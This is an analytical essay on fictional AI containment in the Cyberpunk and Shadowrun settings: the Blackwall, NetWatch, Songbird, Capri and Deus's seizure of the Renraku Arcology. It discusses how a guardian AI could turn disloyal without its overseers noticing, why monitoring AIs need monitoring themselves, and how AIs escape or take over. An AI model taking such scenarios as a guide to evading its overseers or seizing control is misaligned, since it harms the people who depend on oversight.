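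NetWatch still had a practical reason to use an AI. An ordinary firewall follows rules, which work well against programs that somebody has seen before. But rogue AIs in the 2020s were already disguising themselves by doing the work of mindless systems. Catching them meant judging behaviour along the whole border as fast as programs act, which people can't do. The phrase "it can identify" on the fan page matters because an AI that the wall mistakes for something else can get through.

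Sources disagree on whether AIs helped to build the Blackwall. The page in *最后防线* states as fact that they did, and names the helpers as Transcendentals, the minds that supposedly grow out of the Net's own processors, and Ghosts, the copied humans. The Cyberpunk Wiki's article on AIs reports only a persistent rumour of help. TheGamer reports that some people believe NetWatch succeeded because the AIs let it. This is a much weaker claim than help, since it would require only that AIs strong enough to stop the project chose not to.

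In the first version, Transcendentals helped NetWatch build the Blackwall. Before the crash, people disputed whether Transcendentals existed, and nobody had settled whether one could perceive a human being. Working with NetWatch would have answered both questions, yet oddly nobody in these accounts mentions this. Help from Ghosts is easier to believe, because they had been human and could presumably talk to NetWatch's engineers, and those in Ghost World had their own reasons to fear the R.A.B.I.D.S.

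The Blackwall also keeps people out of the Old Net. Some AIs may have wanted this, because NetWatch's agents had hunted them for years and the partition ended most of that. This motive doesn't easily explain why AIs keep testing the wall for weaknesses, but the attackers need not be the AIs that helped build it. The builders might have wanted protection from the attackers as much as NetWatch did. If any of the builders later changed their minds, though, they would know the wall better than most of the people who guard it.

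### If the guard goes rogue

The fan page calls the Blackwall a band-aid because an AI that keeps out rogue AIs could go rogue itself. The Voodoo Boys, a gang of netrunners in Night City's Pacifica district, believe this is bound to happen. They want to remove the wall and be on good terms with the AIs when they return.

The Blackwall has only one job, but that doesn't limit what it might do to get the job done. Shadowrun's Mirage also had a single task, and took Seattle's part of the Matrix offline to finish it. The Blackwall could do similar harm while remaining loyal. If it became too suspicious, it could start to treat ordinary human traffic as rogue AIs in disguise, and it might judge a network with no users to be the safest.

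The Blackwall could also change sides, or something else could take its place. In the 2020s, rogue AIs got onto other AIs' hardware by bargaining with them or killing them. If either method worked on the Blackwall, NetWatch might not notice, because the wall would still be there and still be stopping intruders. NetWatch can count the AIs that the wall turns back, but not the ones it lets through on purpose. Testing the wall with a captured rogue wouldn't show whether it was loyal, since a disloyal wall could stop that one and admit the next. A second AI could monitor the Blackwall, but it would need monitoring too.

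None of this makes the Voodoo Boys right. The wall could go rogue, but that doesn't mean it will, and nothing in these accounts shows that it has done so by 2077. Their plan also depends on the AIs being grateful. According to the fan page, AIs from beyond the wall commonly treat human life with contempt, which doesn't suggest that they would be.

There is better evidence that the wall leaks. *最后防线* quotes, in Chinese, a conversation in which the NetWatch agent Bryce Mosley tells V that everyone thinks the wall is impassable, but that it is more like a torn plastic bag stuck over a draughty window. His account deserves attention because he is playing down his own organisation's greatest achievement. But he also has a motive to exaggerate, since he is then working against the Voodoo Boys and gains if V takes the danger seriously. The database entry on the Blackwall partly supports him. It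 mentions mysterious attacks in cyberspace that NetWatch's agents failed to cover up in time, and presents them as a sign that the wall may be weaker than people imagine.

Limited technology may do more than the Blackwall to keep the AIs from acting in the physical world. Cunningham tells V that they desperately want bodies of some kind, that current technology is too crude to provide them on a large scale, and that "this will not last". She has lived among these AIs for decades and may know more about them than anyone at NetWatch, though she is one of them by the setting's definition. If she is right, the Blackwall's good record is partly luck, and better hardware on the human side could make it much less adequate.

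### The netrunners on the far side

According to the database entry on the Blackwall, wild AIs had begun to threaten corporations, usually the ones that had created them, and NetWatch decided to cut its losses. It sent dozens of its best netrunners to create the barrier, which appeared without warning. Every netrunner on the far side at the time lost any safe way to disconnect, and none could survive there indefinitely.

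Those netrunners had presumably gone in through an entrance that NetWatch had failed to seal, to look for old data or to see what was there. Most were probably breaking some rule. According to the entry, NetWatch got rid of two problems at once, the AIs and the hackers who had been giving it trouble. The entry doesn't treat the hackers' deaths as a regrettable accident, though it doesn't prove that NetWatch intended them.

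NetWatch had a plausible reason for secrecy. It had no obvious way to warn people inside the Old Net without also warning the AIs, which could then have rushed across before the barrier closed. A warning on the CitiNets would have been safer. It would have missed anyone already inside, but it could have stopped others from going in during the last few days. Even that might have revealed the project, and NetWatch seems to have decided that keeping it secret mattered more than saving lives.

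The people who died had not made the military AIs, and few can have had any part in the DataKrash. The companies got protection from the AIs they had built. According to the same entry, corporate propaganda in the following years presented NetWatch's agents as defenders of the people who had raised humanity's last line of defence.

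## How NetWatch guards the Blackwall and who crosses it

In Cyberpunk RED and Cyberpunk 2077, NetWatch began as a private security firm in Britain in 1991, according to a companion post to *最后防线* that reproduces the fan wiki's page on NetWatch. A 2013 treaty between the United States and Europe turned the firm into a worldwide police agency with its headquarters in London. In the original Cyberpunk 2020 history, there is no such firm, and NetWatch originates in a treaty between the United Nations and the World Communications Network. That older version is probably why TheGamer credits the UN with creating NetWatch.

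Governments, corporations and other large organisations fund, equip and staff NetWatch. The source page mentions no court or regulator that could overrule it, so in practice it may answer mainly to its backers. During the Fourth Corporate War, it did try to discipline two of the largest corporations, Arasaka and Militech, with a communications embargo, but this barely slowed the fighting.

NetWatch has far more power over individual hackers. Its netrunners, nicknamed NetCops, Wolves, Weasels and Icemen, each patrol a "beat" that may cover a city or a continent. They mainly try to arrest and imprison people, but they also use black ICE to maim or kill. Netrunners also run the organisation. Dan Rendell, a former Night City detective who appears in RED, holds a low rank because he isn't a netrunner.

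The video game's database entry, which the post copies in Chinese, lists NetWatch's other duties as guarding corporate data fortresses, removing malicious software and hunting unlicensed AIs. If NetWatch leaves licensed AIs alone, that would help explain why Delamain can run a taxi company in peace. The entry also mocks the heroic image of NetWatch in corporate propaganda. According to the entry, anyone who breaks the terms of use sent to every user can become NetWatch's enemy, and a keen recruit at the nearest branch will open a file on them. The entry has no named author and its sarcasm is a reason for caution, but the game's most important NetWatch agent behaves much as the entry would lead a player to expect.

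### Why the Voodoo Boys want to get through

The Voodoo Boys lead the Haitian community in Night City's Pacifica district. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, climate change destroyed Haiti in 2062, and many refugees came to build a resort in Pacifica. The investors later pulled out, but the workers stayed in the half-finished hotels. Netrunners among them took charge of the district and fought off eviction attempts. Outsiders named the group after an unrelated gang of the 2020s, and nobody outside it knows what its members call themselves.

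The Voodoo Boys have adapted their religion to the Net. They look to eternal life as data and to all-knowing AIs, as older believers looked to heaven and the supernatural, and their priests are elite netrunners. They fund this by stealing corporate secrets and hacking for hire.

Accounts differ on what they want from the AIs. Tomaszkiewicz, the quest director, told TheGamer that they want to see what is on the other side, including its lost data and old programs, and the site adds that they hope to enlist the AIs to help humanity progress. According to *最后防线*, they court the AIs because they think the wall is bound to fall. The same page also mentions unnamed netrunner groups that expect free AIs to help them conquer the virtual world. A gang could hold all these hopes at once, but agreeing to help humanity would commit an AI to something very different from helping a gang rule the Net.

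Tomaszkiewicz compared going to the Blackwall to suicide and claimed that no netrunner who tried to breach it had ever returned. In the finished game, however, V returns. The story may have changed during development, or he may only have been describing what people in Night City believe.

### The agent in the mall

V, the player's character, has a stolen biochip in their brain. It holds a digital copy of Johnny Silverhand, a rock star from the 2020s, and the copy is slowly overwriting V's mind. V needs someone who understands copied minds, and the obvious choice is Alt Cunningham, Silverhand's dead girlfriend, who wrote Soulkiller and is now a digital copy herself. The Voodoo Boys know how to reach her, but they want V to do a job for them first.

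The job exists because of Evelyn Parker, who planned the theft of the chip. While trying to sell it to NetWatch, she told its agents what the Voodoo Boys were doing, according to TV Tropes. NetWatch sent Bryce Mosley to Pacifica, where he offered a rival gang, the Animals, control of the Grand Imperial Mall in return for their help. He broke into the Voodoo Boys' local network and trapped two of their netrunners in it, including their leader, Brigitte. Her deputy, Placide, sends V to find Mosley.

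Destructoid's *Should you side with NetWatch or Voodoo Boys in Cyberpunk 2077?* gives the fullest account of what happens next. Placide has secretly loaded V with a virus that will kill every NetWatch agent connected to the target, and he expects it to kill V too. Mosley explains this when V reaches him, and offers to remove the virus. He adds that the gang has a word for someone in V's position, which Dot Esports gives as "ranyon", a disposable agent. According to Gamepressure, Mosley will also release his two prisoners if V lets him keep the data he has collected.

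He backs up the offer by calling the Blackwall "a torn-open trash bag taped over a busted window", as TV Tropes quotes the English script. He first asks V to guess how many attacks from behind the wall NetWatch stopped in the past year, but he never gives the number. He says nobody in Night City outside NetWatch knows it or wants to. His claim that the wall needs constant repair may be true, but it also gives people a good reason to keep funding NetWatch.

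If V accepts, Mosley removes the virus and secretly installs a tracker in its place. NetWatch uses the tracker to attack while V and the gang's netrunners are in the Net to meet Cunningham, the AI the gang has worked hard to reach. Cunningham saves V, but all the connected Voodoo Boys die, and V has to fight Placide and the others when V wakes. Destructoid's account implies that the NetWatch attack killed the netrunners, while TV Tropes says that Cunningham did.

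If V refuses, V knocks Mosley out and connects to him, and Placide sets off the virus. Mosley and every agent on his local network die. V survives only because of the biochip. Brigitte calms everyone down and provides what V needs to contact Cunningham. After the meeting, she admits that the gang was using V all along. V can attack the Voodoo Boys or leave. If V leaves, the gang eventually crosses the Blackwall with Cunningham's help and vanishes from public view. The Cyberpunk Wiki bases this on a later conversation with Jean Rochelin, so players hear about the crossing second-hand.

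GamesRadar+'s *The best Cyberpunk 2077 NetWatch Agent choice explained* describes the choice between the NetWatch agent and the Voodoo Boys as much less consequential than it seems. That is true for V, who meets Cunningham either way, but the choice decides whether the Voodoo Boys live to cross the Blackwall. In both branches, V also works for people who have planted software in V's head without consent, though NetWatch's software is less deadly to V.

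### Alt Cunningham and the ghost towns

The Voodoo Boys send V through the Blackwall to reach Cunningham. They use Silverhand as bait, hoping she will show herself to someone from her former life. During the crossing, V relives Silverhand's memories of her. Cunningham recognises Silverhand and takes him and V to a safe place on the far side.

According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, Arasaka had her kidnapped in 2013 to make her rebuild Soulkiller, then used it on her. Silverhand stormed the building to save her but killed her body by disconnecting her from the mainframe, not realising that her mind was still inside. Ten years later, during another raid on Arasaka, Spider Murphy scattered the surviving copy into the Net, hoping to retrieve it someday. After the war the copy set up a haven for other victims of Soulkiller. Before the Ghost World in Hong Kong existed, the haven's server was rumoured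 to be in Night City or northern Canada. Smaller refuges, called ghost towns, lie hidden around the Old Net, and she is rumoured to have founded almost all of them.

When V meets her, she denies being Alt Cunningham. She says that the woman died in Silverhand's arms and that she is only an image left in the Net. She keeps a human appearance because a mind that spends long enough in the Net without one goes insane. *最后防线* reports that she similarly advises anyone who wants to survive beyond the wall to take a human form, so as not to dissolve into pure data. If she is right, some of the AIs that now seem most alien could be people who gave up their human form, which would make it even harder to say who the Blackwall should keep out.

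Cunningham doesn't regard V's illness as her problem, but she wants access to Mikoshi, the system where Arasaka keeps its captured and copied minds. V and Silverhand offer to get her in. In return she will use Soulkiller to copy V's mind, separate it from Silverhand's and put it back in V's body.

Most routes through the game lead to this raid, in which Cunningham kills all the staff near Mikoshi, destroys it and forces every mind stored there to merge with her. Some were customers who had paid Arasaka to preserve them, and others were victims of Soulkiller, for whom she had once built a refuge. The game's database entry describes her as closer to a rogue AI than to a human being after her years beyond the wall, which may explain her actions. She may also see merging as a rescue.

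Cunningham then keeps her promise to V, but tells V that the chip has altered V's body so much that V would live only about six months in it, while Silverhand could live in it without difficulty. The player decides which of them returns. The other goes beyond the Blackwall with Cunningham and, according to *最后防线*, will fuse with her like the minds from Mikoshi. Whoever goes therefore probably does not survive as a separate person. In other endings, neither goes beyond the Blackwall with her. Arasaka's cure and the cure in *Phantom Liberty* both erase Silverhand's copy.

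The raid is also the most serious containment failure in the main game, although nobody breaks the Blackwall. V lets Cunningham into Arasaka's systems from the human side. A stronger wall or more patrols might not have prevented that, because V had a good reason to help her.

### Maelstrom and Lilith

Maelstrom, a gang whose members replace much of their faces with machinery, uses rituals to call to the AIs. V discovers this on a job for Regina Jones, a fixer who arranges work for mercenaries. Jones is trying to understand cyberpsychosis, the violent breakdowns that some people with implants suffer. In an alley set up for a ritual, V finds several dead gang members and one who mutters about "Lilith" before he dies. A text on his body describes a live sacrifice to "the abyss", apparently the Old Net. Another member, Zaria Hughes, climbs out of a freezer with glowing red eyes and attacks. A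 text on her implies that the gang wanted to trade a sacrifice for digital rebirth. The others had "killed" Hughes and revived her as part of the ritual, and she had then slaughtered them.

All of this happens in front of the player, but nobody sees Lilith answer. The page in *最后防线* still states as fact that Maelstrom summoned a rogue AI of that name, and the Cyberpunk Wiki lists Lilith among the period's notable AIs. TV Tropes notes other references to Lilith in the game and says an AI may have possessed Hughes, but that contact with the Old Net alone could also have driven her mad.

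Hughes's cyberpsychosis also has a plainer explanation that doesn't require an AI. Jones's research finally blames the condition on a mixture of botched or experimental implants, drugs and psychological trauma. Hughes belonged to a gang notorious for experimental implants, and her friends had just killed her and put her in a freezer. The database entry quoted in *Gangs in Cyberpunk 2077* adds that Maelstrom profits from rumours about its madness, but the people who held the ritual seem to have believed in it rather than staged it for publicity, and it killed them.

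Some people reach the Blackwall against their will. The Scavengers, who murder people for their implants, connect a captured netrunner directly to it and sell a recording of his death as entertainment.

### Jefferson Peralez and the blue-eyed people

Players who suspect that AIs are already through the Blackwall often point to Jefferson Peralez, a candidate for mayor of Night City. He and his wife, Elizabeth, have had a break-in that he can't fully remember. According to TV Tropes, V finds a hidden surveillance room that the couple's own security company installed in their home, a surveillance van outside, and logs of changes in the couple's behaviour. Somebody is rewriting their memories remotely. Elizabeth once asked Jefferson about visiting his brother's grave, and he told her that he was an only child. The city's columbarium has a niche for an Antonio Peralez, who may be the brother or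 just someone with the same surname.

Elizabeth wants V to keep the truth from her husband, Peralez. Someone hacks V's brain to deliver a warning before V's last meeting with him, and a man known as Mr. Blue Eyes watches the meeting from a nearby balcony. The player never learns who Mr. Blue Eyes works for. V can't rescue Peralez, whatever V decides to tell him. If V tells him the truth, he later calls in a panic, convinced that Elizabeth is working with "them" and planning to drug him. If V keeps quiet, he later reports that they have changed him again.

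The game therefore shows that someone controls a leading politician, but the idea that a rogue AI is responsible starts as Silverhand's guess. V half-jokingly suggests aliens. Mr. Blue Eyes' name recalls the urban legend of "blue eyed people", who are AIs in human bodies, and TV Tropes lists two more clues. First, V automatically lowers any gun aimed at him, which could mean that his side has hacked V. This clue is weak because games often protect characters this way for practical reasons. Second, the scrambled red text in the warning resembles the effects that *Phantom Liberty* uses for hostile AIs. This is better evidence because the same studio made both, but designers also reuse effects.

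People could have done all of it. Silverhand recognises an antenna on the roof as an old type that Militech used, and TV Tropes considers the possibility that the country's president, formerly head of Militech, is grooming a puppet. Night City's brothels already use a chip that lets an AI control a worker's body and then wipes the worker's memory of the session. Someone with money could presumably adapt it for use on a politician without help from beyond the Blackwall. The chip also makes the legend less far-fetched. The shortage of bodies that Cunningham describes would only limit a large-scale takeover, since a conspiracy would need just a few.

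Another possible leak is a set of garbled messages on terminals in an abandoned Militech bunker, with fragments such as "can you hear us?" TV Tropes attributes them to the netrunners whom NetWatch trapped when it raised the wall. They could be old recordings, since nobody could survive behind the wall indefinitely. If they are recent, an AI may be writing them to match what a rescuer would want to hear.

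### Whether it pays to befriend the AIs early

Even if the Voodoo Boys are right that the Blackwall must fail, it doesn't follow that anyone should bring it down now. If the wall had a one-in-fifty chance of failing each year, it would almost certainly fail eventually, but it would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting another twenty years. Breaking it early would give up time that people could use to repair it, build something better or learn more about the AIs.

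The Voodoo Boys could reply that waiting is risky if other people are also trying to get through. If the AIs favour whoever frees them, the first group to act will get the reward, and Maelstrom is already trying. Opening the wall could therefore make sense for the gang and still cause the disaster it fears. A bank run works in a similar way, because each customer is safer withdrawing money before the others do, but together they can ruin a bank that would have survived.

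The gang also has less to lose than most. NetWatch protects a Net built largely for corporations, and corporations abandoned the Haitians in Pacifica. But the people of Pacifica have implants like everyone else, and nothing suggests that hostile AIs would spare the humans who had helped them.

The Voodoo Boys also need a partner who can keep a deal. The AIs have no government, so Cunningham can make promises for herself but not for Lilith. Cunningham's conduct towards V is the best evidence for the Voodoo Boys' case, because it shows that at least one AI beyond the Blackwall honours a bargain. But she needed V to get into Mikoshi. Once the wall is down, the Voodoo Boys will have nothing to offer and will depend entirely on the AIs' gratitude. They would be in a stronger position if they made contact but left the wall standing.

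The fan wiki's page on NetWatch also states that AIs helped it build the Blackwall. If that's true, NetWatch itself made contact with AIs, which it now treats as a crime when anyone else attempts it. Its agents can still argue that negotiating from behind a barrier is safer than removing the barrier, but they can't easily argue that all contact is madness.

Mosley would presumably answer that the damaged Blackwall still keeps out most rogue AIs, as long as someone keeps repairing it. That is a sound argument for maintenance, but NetWatch asks people to take it on trust. Because NetWatch keeps the number of attacks secret, outsiders can't tell whether the wall is holding steady or getting worse, which makes the Voodoo Boys' prediction hard to refute. NetWatch could publish a yearly total without revealing where the holes are.

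Wilky LaGuerre, a netrunner known as Slider, raises a more damaging objection from within the gang. He thought piercing the Blackwall was too dangerous, so he broke with Brigitte and took his followers to the walled district of Dogtown. He believes the AIs regard human life as "useless, broken code" that they should erase. If he is right, they won't favour whoever gets through the Blackwall first. NetWatch doesn't appear to have treated his followers as allies. Alan Noël, one of its undercover agents, has spent months spying on the Voodoo Boys in Dogtown by the time V meets him.

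## How governments and companies use the Blackwall as a weapon

The government of the New United States (NUSA) orders a netrunner, Song So Mi, codenamed Songbird, to reach past the Blackwall. Her story is the centre of the expansion *Phantom Liberty*. NetWatch, which guards the Blackwall under a treaty that the NUSA's predecessor helped to make, spies on gangs that might break through it.

### What the NUSA does with Songbird

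Kotaku's *Phantom Liberty's New Ending Is The Perfect Coda To Cyberpunk 2077* describes Songbird as the NUSA's secret weapon, the technological equivalent of a nuclear bomb. If V helps her escape the NUSA, the two connect their implants and manipulate the Blackwall together to kill its soldiers.

The source of Songbird's power is less clear. Kotaku's description suggests that she turns the wall itself on people, but Paweł Gąska, who designed part of her story, describes "an active connection to AIs from beyond Blackwall" in Sameteem's *How Cyberpunk 2077 Phantom Liberty Became a Survival Horror Game*, a repost of an IGN feature by Matt Purslow. If Kotaku is right, somebody has given the Blackwall a second function, although it was supposed to be safe because it had only one. If Gąska is right, every attack opens a channel between hostile AIs and the human network through Songbird's brain.

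Songbird's work with the Blackwall is slowly killing her, according to the Cyberpunk Wiki. Kotaku compares the damage to the way Johnny Silverhand's copy wears away V's mind. Solomon Reed, the NUSA agent who first recruited her, learns of this and promises to help if he can talk to her. Songbird doesn't wait for him and draws V into her escape by promising a cure for them both.

### Why her employers continue

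Nobody in these accounts explains the NUSA's reasoning, but its history suggests some of it. TV Tropes describes the United States after its collapse as a husk that no one thought worth worrying about. It recovered after President Elizabeth Kress annexed Militech, Arasaka's Night City tower fell in 2023, and Rosalind Myers later came to power. The NUSA then fought the Unification War and took back much of its lost territory. Myers used to run Militech, Arasaka's old enemy, and the NUSA's government is still closely tied to it.

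Myers therefore has both national and corporate reasons to want an advantage over Arasaka. If she gave up Songbird, the NUSA would lose that advantage at once, and she couldn't check whether Arasaka was giving up anything in return, since both sides keep such projects secret. The risks are spread much more widely than the benefits. Songbird suffers most of the harm now, but if an AI got loose through her, it would threaten everyone with an implant. Gąska warns players to imagine what would happen if Songbird hacked the whole of Arasaka's headquarters, but someone at Militech might see that as a reason to use her.

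The programme's secrecy weakens any case the NUSA could make for it as a deterrent, because Arasaka can't fear a weapon it doesn't know about. Songbird is more useful for surprise attacks, which are also more likely to make Arasaka build its own weapon.

### Project Cynosure

Long before Songbird, Militech experimented in a bunker with a tool for its netrunners to use deep in the Net, according to the German gaming site MeinMMO. The site dates this work, Project Cynosure, to 67 years before the events of Cyberpunk 2077, which is 2010. The first true AI appeared only in 2013, so the project can hardly have begun as a way of catching rogue AIs, though it may have become one.

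MeinMMO says that the facility closed after the DataKrash, which it dates to 2060. That is about four decades too late for the DataKrash, but it could be the year the facility closed. Militech stopped the research but neither destroyed the bunker nor fully cleared it out. When Songbird needs somewhere to make a stand, she can still connect to the Blackwall from the facility, which is under Night City.

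### "Somewhat Damaged"

Songbird flees to the bunker only if V betrays her in an earlier mission, which forces an irreversible choice between her and Reed. If V chooses Reed, Songbird loses control of her mind, and MaxTac, the police squad that handles cyberpsychos, captures her. Reed and V attack the MaxTac convoy, Songbird escapes into the bunker, and V follows her in a mission called "Somewhat Damaged".

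Songbird first cuts V off from help. In Gamecytus's walkthrough, V loses contact with Reed after connecting to a Militech terminal, and with Silverhand after taking a lift to a restricted floor. Songbird also hacks V's GPS, which removes the minimap and objective markers from the player's screen. She then activates a rogue AI, which takes over a six-legged maintenance robot called a Cerberus and tries to kill V. The robot is well suited to this because, according to MeinMMO, Militech built the model for critical environments, armoured it against radiation and electromagnetic discharges, and made it able to work with an AI.

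No gun or hack can hurt the robot. Patrick Mills, who wrote the first design document, says that players have to understand this the first time it kills them, or they will keep looking for the right weapon. V must find and disable four terminals in the outer part of the bunker to open a door. Behind the door, V has to sabotage three systems by ripping out cables and smashing equipment, and each act of sabotage summons the robot. Finally, the facility locks V in a circular room with the robot, where V survives by staying behind it or keeping ahead of it.

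The robot hunting V runs on a simple program. Level designer Miles Tost explains that the game checks which room V is in and gives the robot a random patrol route through that room, so "really the robot is just on a walk." The team planned a final fight but couldn't get it to work, then decided they didn't want one anyway because beating the robot would have felt like a victory.

In a post reported by GamesRadar+, quest director Paweł Sasko described a deliberate change of genre, made through the "slow loss of all the safety tools", including the map, the markers and finally the connection to Silverhand. The Polish site CHIP.pl notes that the expansion prepares players for losing Silverhand near its beginning, when Songbird shows off by switching him off. Most players probably take it as a trick. Hours later, they find out that she can also do it when V needs him. Tost also wanted the map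 removed so that players would look at the bunker and not at a corner of the screen. The designers therefore had to paint room names on the walls and put a map inside the bunker.

The hunt ends when V talks to Songbird and she powers the robot down. She therefore still has enough control to call the AI off, so MeinMMO's description of her as controlled by the Blackwall is incomplete. The NUSA's weapon depends on Songbird's judgment, even though the NUSA has nearly destroyed her.

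### What each ending leaves

On the way through the bunker, V sees Songbird's past in reverse order, back to her friends in Brooklyn before Reed found her. She then asks V to kill her so that she won't go back to the NUSA. If V sided with her in the first place, there is a different second choice. On the train to a rocket that will take her to the Moon for treatment, she admits that there is only one dose of the cure and that she always meant to keep it. V can put her on the rocket or call Reed. VULKK's *Cyberpunk 2077 Black Steel in the Hour of Chaos Guide* (2024) lists the four results, each with its own achievement:

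| V first sides with | V then | Who has the weapon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Songbird | sends her to the Moon | Nobody, if the cure ends her connection to the AIs |
| Songbird | hands her to Reed | The NUSA |
| Reed | refuses to kill her | The NUSA |
| Reed | kills her | Nobody, until the NUSA finds another netrunner |

The NUSA uses Songbird as a weapon and offers V the cure in exchange for her, so V can be cured only in the two endings where Songbird goes back to the NUSA. Mills thought of killing her as "the mercy option" and wanted handing her back to feel "gross". Handing her back is also the worse choice for anyone worried about the AIs, because it returns a damaged woman who is connected to them to the people who damaged her.

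Sending Songbird to the Moon is harder to judge. It gets her away from the NUSA, but she has lied to everyone who could help her, and the outcome depends on a cure that V never sees working. Her death removes the most immediate danger, but the NUSA keeps whatever it learned by using her. None of the four choices repairs the Blackwall or stops the government from trying again.

### The Canto and the Erebus

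V can also leave the bunker with blueprints for two similar weapons. GameSpot's *How To Get The Blackwall Quickhack And Erebus Weapon* explains that they are available only in "Somewhat Damaged", so only a V who betrayed Songbird can get them. The Militech Canto is a cyberdeck that lets V attack people through the Blackwall. Given its maker and where V finds the plans, it may be the tool that Cynosure was meant to produce, or a descendant of it. The Erebus is a submachine gun whose bullets carry dark energy from beyond the Blackwall, according to the in-game description given in Mixorygame's *How to Get the Blackwall Quickhack and Erebus Weapon*. To build either weapon, V takes a part from the Cerberus to Yoko, a trader who can convert it into a component.

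The player thus faces a smaller version of the NUSA's temptation. One of MeinMMO's editors found it very hard to betray Songbird and did it only to see the mission once, but she kept that outcome because of a powerful weapon, presumably one of these two.

Alt Cunningham warns V that the AIs want bodies, but only after V has acquired the Canto or the Erebus, according to a footnote on the Cyberpunk Wiki. By then V has seen one of these AIs use one old robot, and is carrying a weapon that works by letting their power through. Songbird, the Canto and the Erebus show that people on the human side are already working on the connection to the AIs for their own purposes.

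### Arasaka's version in *Edgerunners 2*

The second season of the animated series *Cyberpunk: Edgerunners*, which Netflix released in October 2026, shows that the NUSA was right to suspect its rival. In GamesRadar+'s *Cyberpunk loremaster confirms year of Edgerunners 2*, Mills places the story in 2078, a year after the game. The season follows several people who want a stolen chip that holds Capri, an AI made from many copied human minds. GamesRadar+'s *Soulkiller returns in Cyberpunk* calls her a "Blackwall-style AI" and an Arasaka superweapon. What's on Netflix's *Cyberpunk Edgerunners 2 Ending Explained & Does It Set Up Season 3?* credits her to Kang Tao, a newer corporation. This is probably a mistake, because the thieves take the chip from Arasaka and one of Capri's main creators used to work there.

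The season adds less about the Blackwall than these descriptions suggest. GamesRadar+ says only that Capri can "seemingly" tap into it, and uses this to explain her power to move matter around her. She is made of copied people, so she may not have come from beyond the Blackwall. The season also doesn't settle what happened to Songbird or V. The showrunner, Bartosz Sztybor, told GamesRadar+ that the makers didn't want to choose an official ending for the game.

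Arasaka tried to contain Capri with a new method, designing her so that she can't function without a human host. This was supposed to stop the weapon from getting out of control. According to The Cinemaholic, almost nobody was compatible with her. Arasaka searched for candidates and sent mercenaries to fetch one of them, a man called D. They wiped out his whole community before discovering that he was away. Arasaka eventually shelved the project but kept the chip, much as Militech had kept the Cynosure bunker, and thieves put Capri back into use.

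The safeguard also depended on Capri's hosts to limit her, but both want her, even though they know she gradually replaces the mind of anyone who carries her. Talia, a terminally ill young woman whose body Capri is healing, gives in on the condition that Capri kill her father, who has just murdered her mother. D first uses Capri for revenge and later takes the chip out of Talia's head because he misses Capri. By then Kang Tao has called in an airstrike and a scientist has shut down all electronics within a mile, but neither has stopped Capri.

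Capri and D are last seen flying towards a light in the sky, apparently a satellite she had been watching. The Cinemaholic's *Cyberpunk Edgerunners* suggests that she wants to stop needing a human body, because any host can die and leave her trapped on the chip. If so, she wants the opposite of what the AIs behind the Blackwall want. Arasaka understands her best but doesn't know where she is, and it has a strong reason not to warn anyone because it wants to hide that she ever existed.

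## How an AI was sealed inside the Renraku Arcology

Shadowrun has an older counterpart to Arasaka's idea of building a restraint into Capri. In FASA's 1998 sourcebook *Renraku Arcology: Shutdown*, Renraku gives itself a way to kill the AI Deus, but Deus still takes over the company's Seattle tower. Soldiers then surround the building for about sixteen months while Deus experiments on the people inside.

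### A building that needed nothing from the city

According to Wikipedia's *Shadowrun timeline*, Renraku started building the arcology in 2040. Its official name is the Self-Contained Industrial-Residential Environment, or SCIRE. It stands about a kilometre high and has 342 floors, with a shopping mall, an amusement park, factories and the headquarters of Renraku's North American division. The Shadowrun Wiki places its fusion reactors on the underground levels. Residents could live, work and shop without going outside, and the lights would presumably stay on if the rest of Seattle lost power. This self-sufficiency would appeal to residents, but it would also make the building hard for an army to besiege.

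Renraku wanted a program to run the arcology. In 2049 it had developed the first "semi-autonomous knowbot", a program that does complicated work with little supervision, and it intended Deus to be a much more capable one. The job required access to the doors, lifts, air supply and drones, so Deus already had that access when it stopped taking orders in 2059.

After Morgan's escapes, Renraku had added the failsafe to punish Deus if it left. Inazo Aneki, the head of Renraku, also had "kill codes" that could disable Deus inside the arcology. Wikipedia's timeline describes the codes as hard-wired, which presumably means they acted on the hardware itself, where Deus couldn't rewrite them. It isn't clear whether the codes and the failsafe belonged to one system.

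Renraku's safeguards against losing an expensive program a second time did not limit what Deus could do to the residents. They were not triggered when Deus stayed in the arcology and locked the doors. The kill codes should have covered this case, but Aneki apparently had to take them into the building himself, and by then Deus controlled it.

### The doors close

Deus locked down the arcology on 19 December 2059. The Shadowrun Wiki lists more than 100,000 residents, visitors and Christmas shoppers inside, while another version of the article gives 90,000 occupants. The smaller number may cover only residents, since a large mall could easily hold ten thousand shoppers in the week before Christmas. According to fan retellings, several thousand people died in the takeover itself. The sourcebook describes a traffic jam in the car park, frozen mid-evacuation, so some people must have recognized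 the danger early enough to reach their cars.

The public heard that the arcology had closed to visitors indefinitely because of problems with its computer systems, which was true but incomplete.

Catalyst Game Labs, which now sells the sourcebook, also says in its description that "the Matrix is off-line". It isn't clear from the published summaries who disconnected it. Deus and Renraku had equally good reasons to, since deckers could otherwise attack Deus from anywhere in the world, and Deus might use a working connection to get around the failsafe. If Deus cut the link, it could presumably also restore it, so a dead connection would have been weak evidence that Deus was contained.

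Two other things probably did more to hold Deus in, and both were in place before it shut the doors. Deus believed the failsafe would kill it if it left. It also lived in an ultraviolet host, a rare kind of computer system so powerful that its virtual world feels as real as the physical one. Few others existed, so Deus would have had trouble finding another suitable machine even without the failsafe.

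### What Renraku kept from the soldiers

Corporations in Shadowrun have legal powers that make such a siege awkward. Phoenix Gaming Club's *Reference* (2009), a player-made history of the setting, lists a 1999 court decision that let corporations keep private armed forces and one in 2000 that gave multinationals the rights of foreign governments. Wikipedia's timeline dates the second decision to 2001. The arcology was therefore legally something like an embassy. The army of the United Canadian and American States (UCAS), the successor to the United States and Canada, could surround it from the street, but entering without permission would have been close to an invasion.

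The army set up its quarantine zone on 3 January 2060, fifteen days after the doors closed, according to the Shadowrun Wiki, which cites the sourcebook. Renraku probably spent those two weeks hoping to fix the problem itself. Its personnel then stood in the cordon with the soldiers. On 18 January, five of Deus's human fighters came out under cover of an illusion and opened fire, killing more than thirty people from both forces. Illusions in Shadowrun are usually spells, which programs can't cast, so Deus may already have had a captive magician working for it.

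Rumours that an AI had taken over and was performing brutal experiments on its captives reached the hackers' message board Shadowland only on 9 or 10 February, more than seven weeks into the siege. A few days earlier, Aneki had begun an indefinite leave of absence and left Haruhiko Nakada in charge of the company.

How much Renraku knew is less clear. According to Catalyst's description, "not even Renraku knows what's really going on", but the company had built both the AI and the means to kill it, and had already seen Morgan turn against her makers. Perhaps a few senior people guessed at once and told nobody. In that case, junior staff, including those in the cordon, may have known no more than the soldiers beside them.

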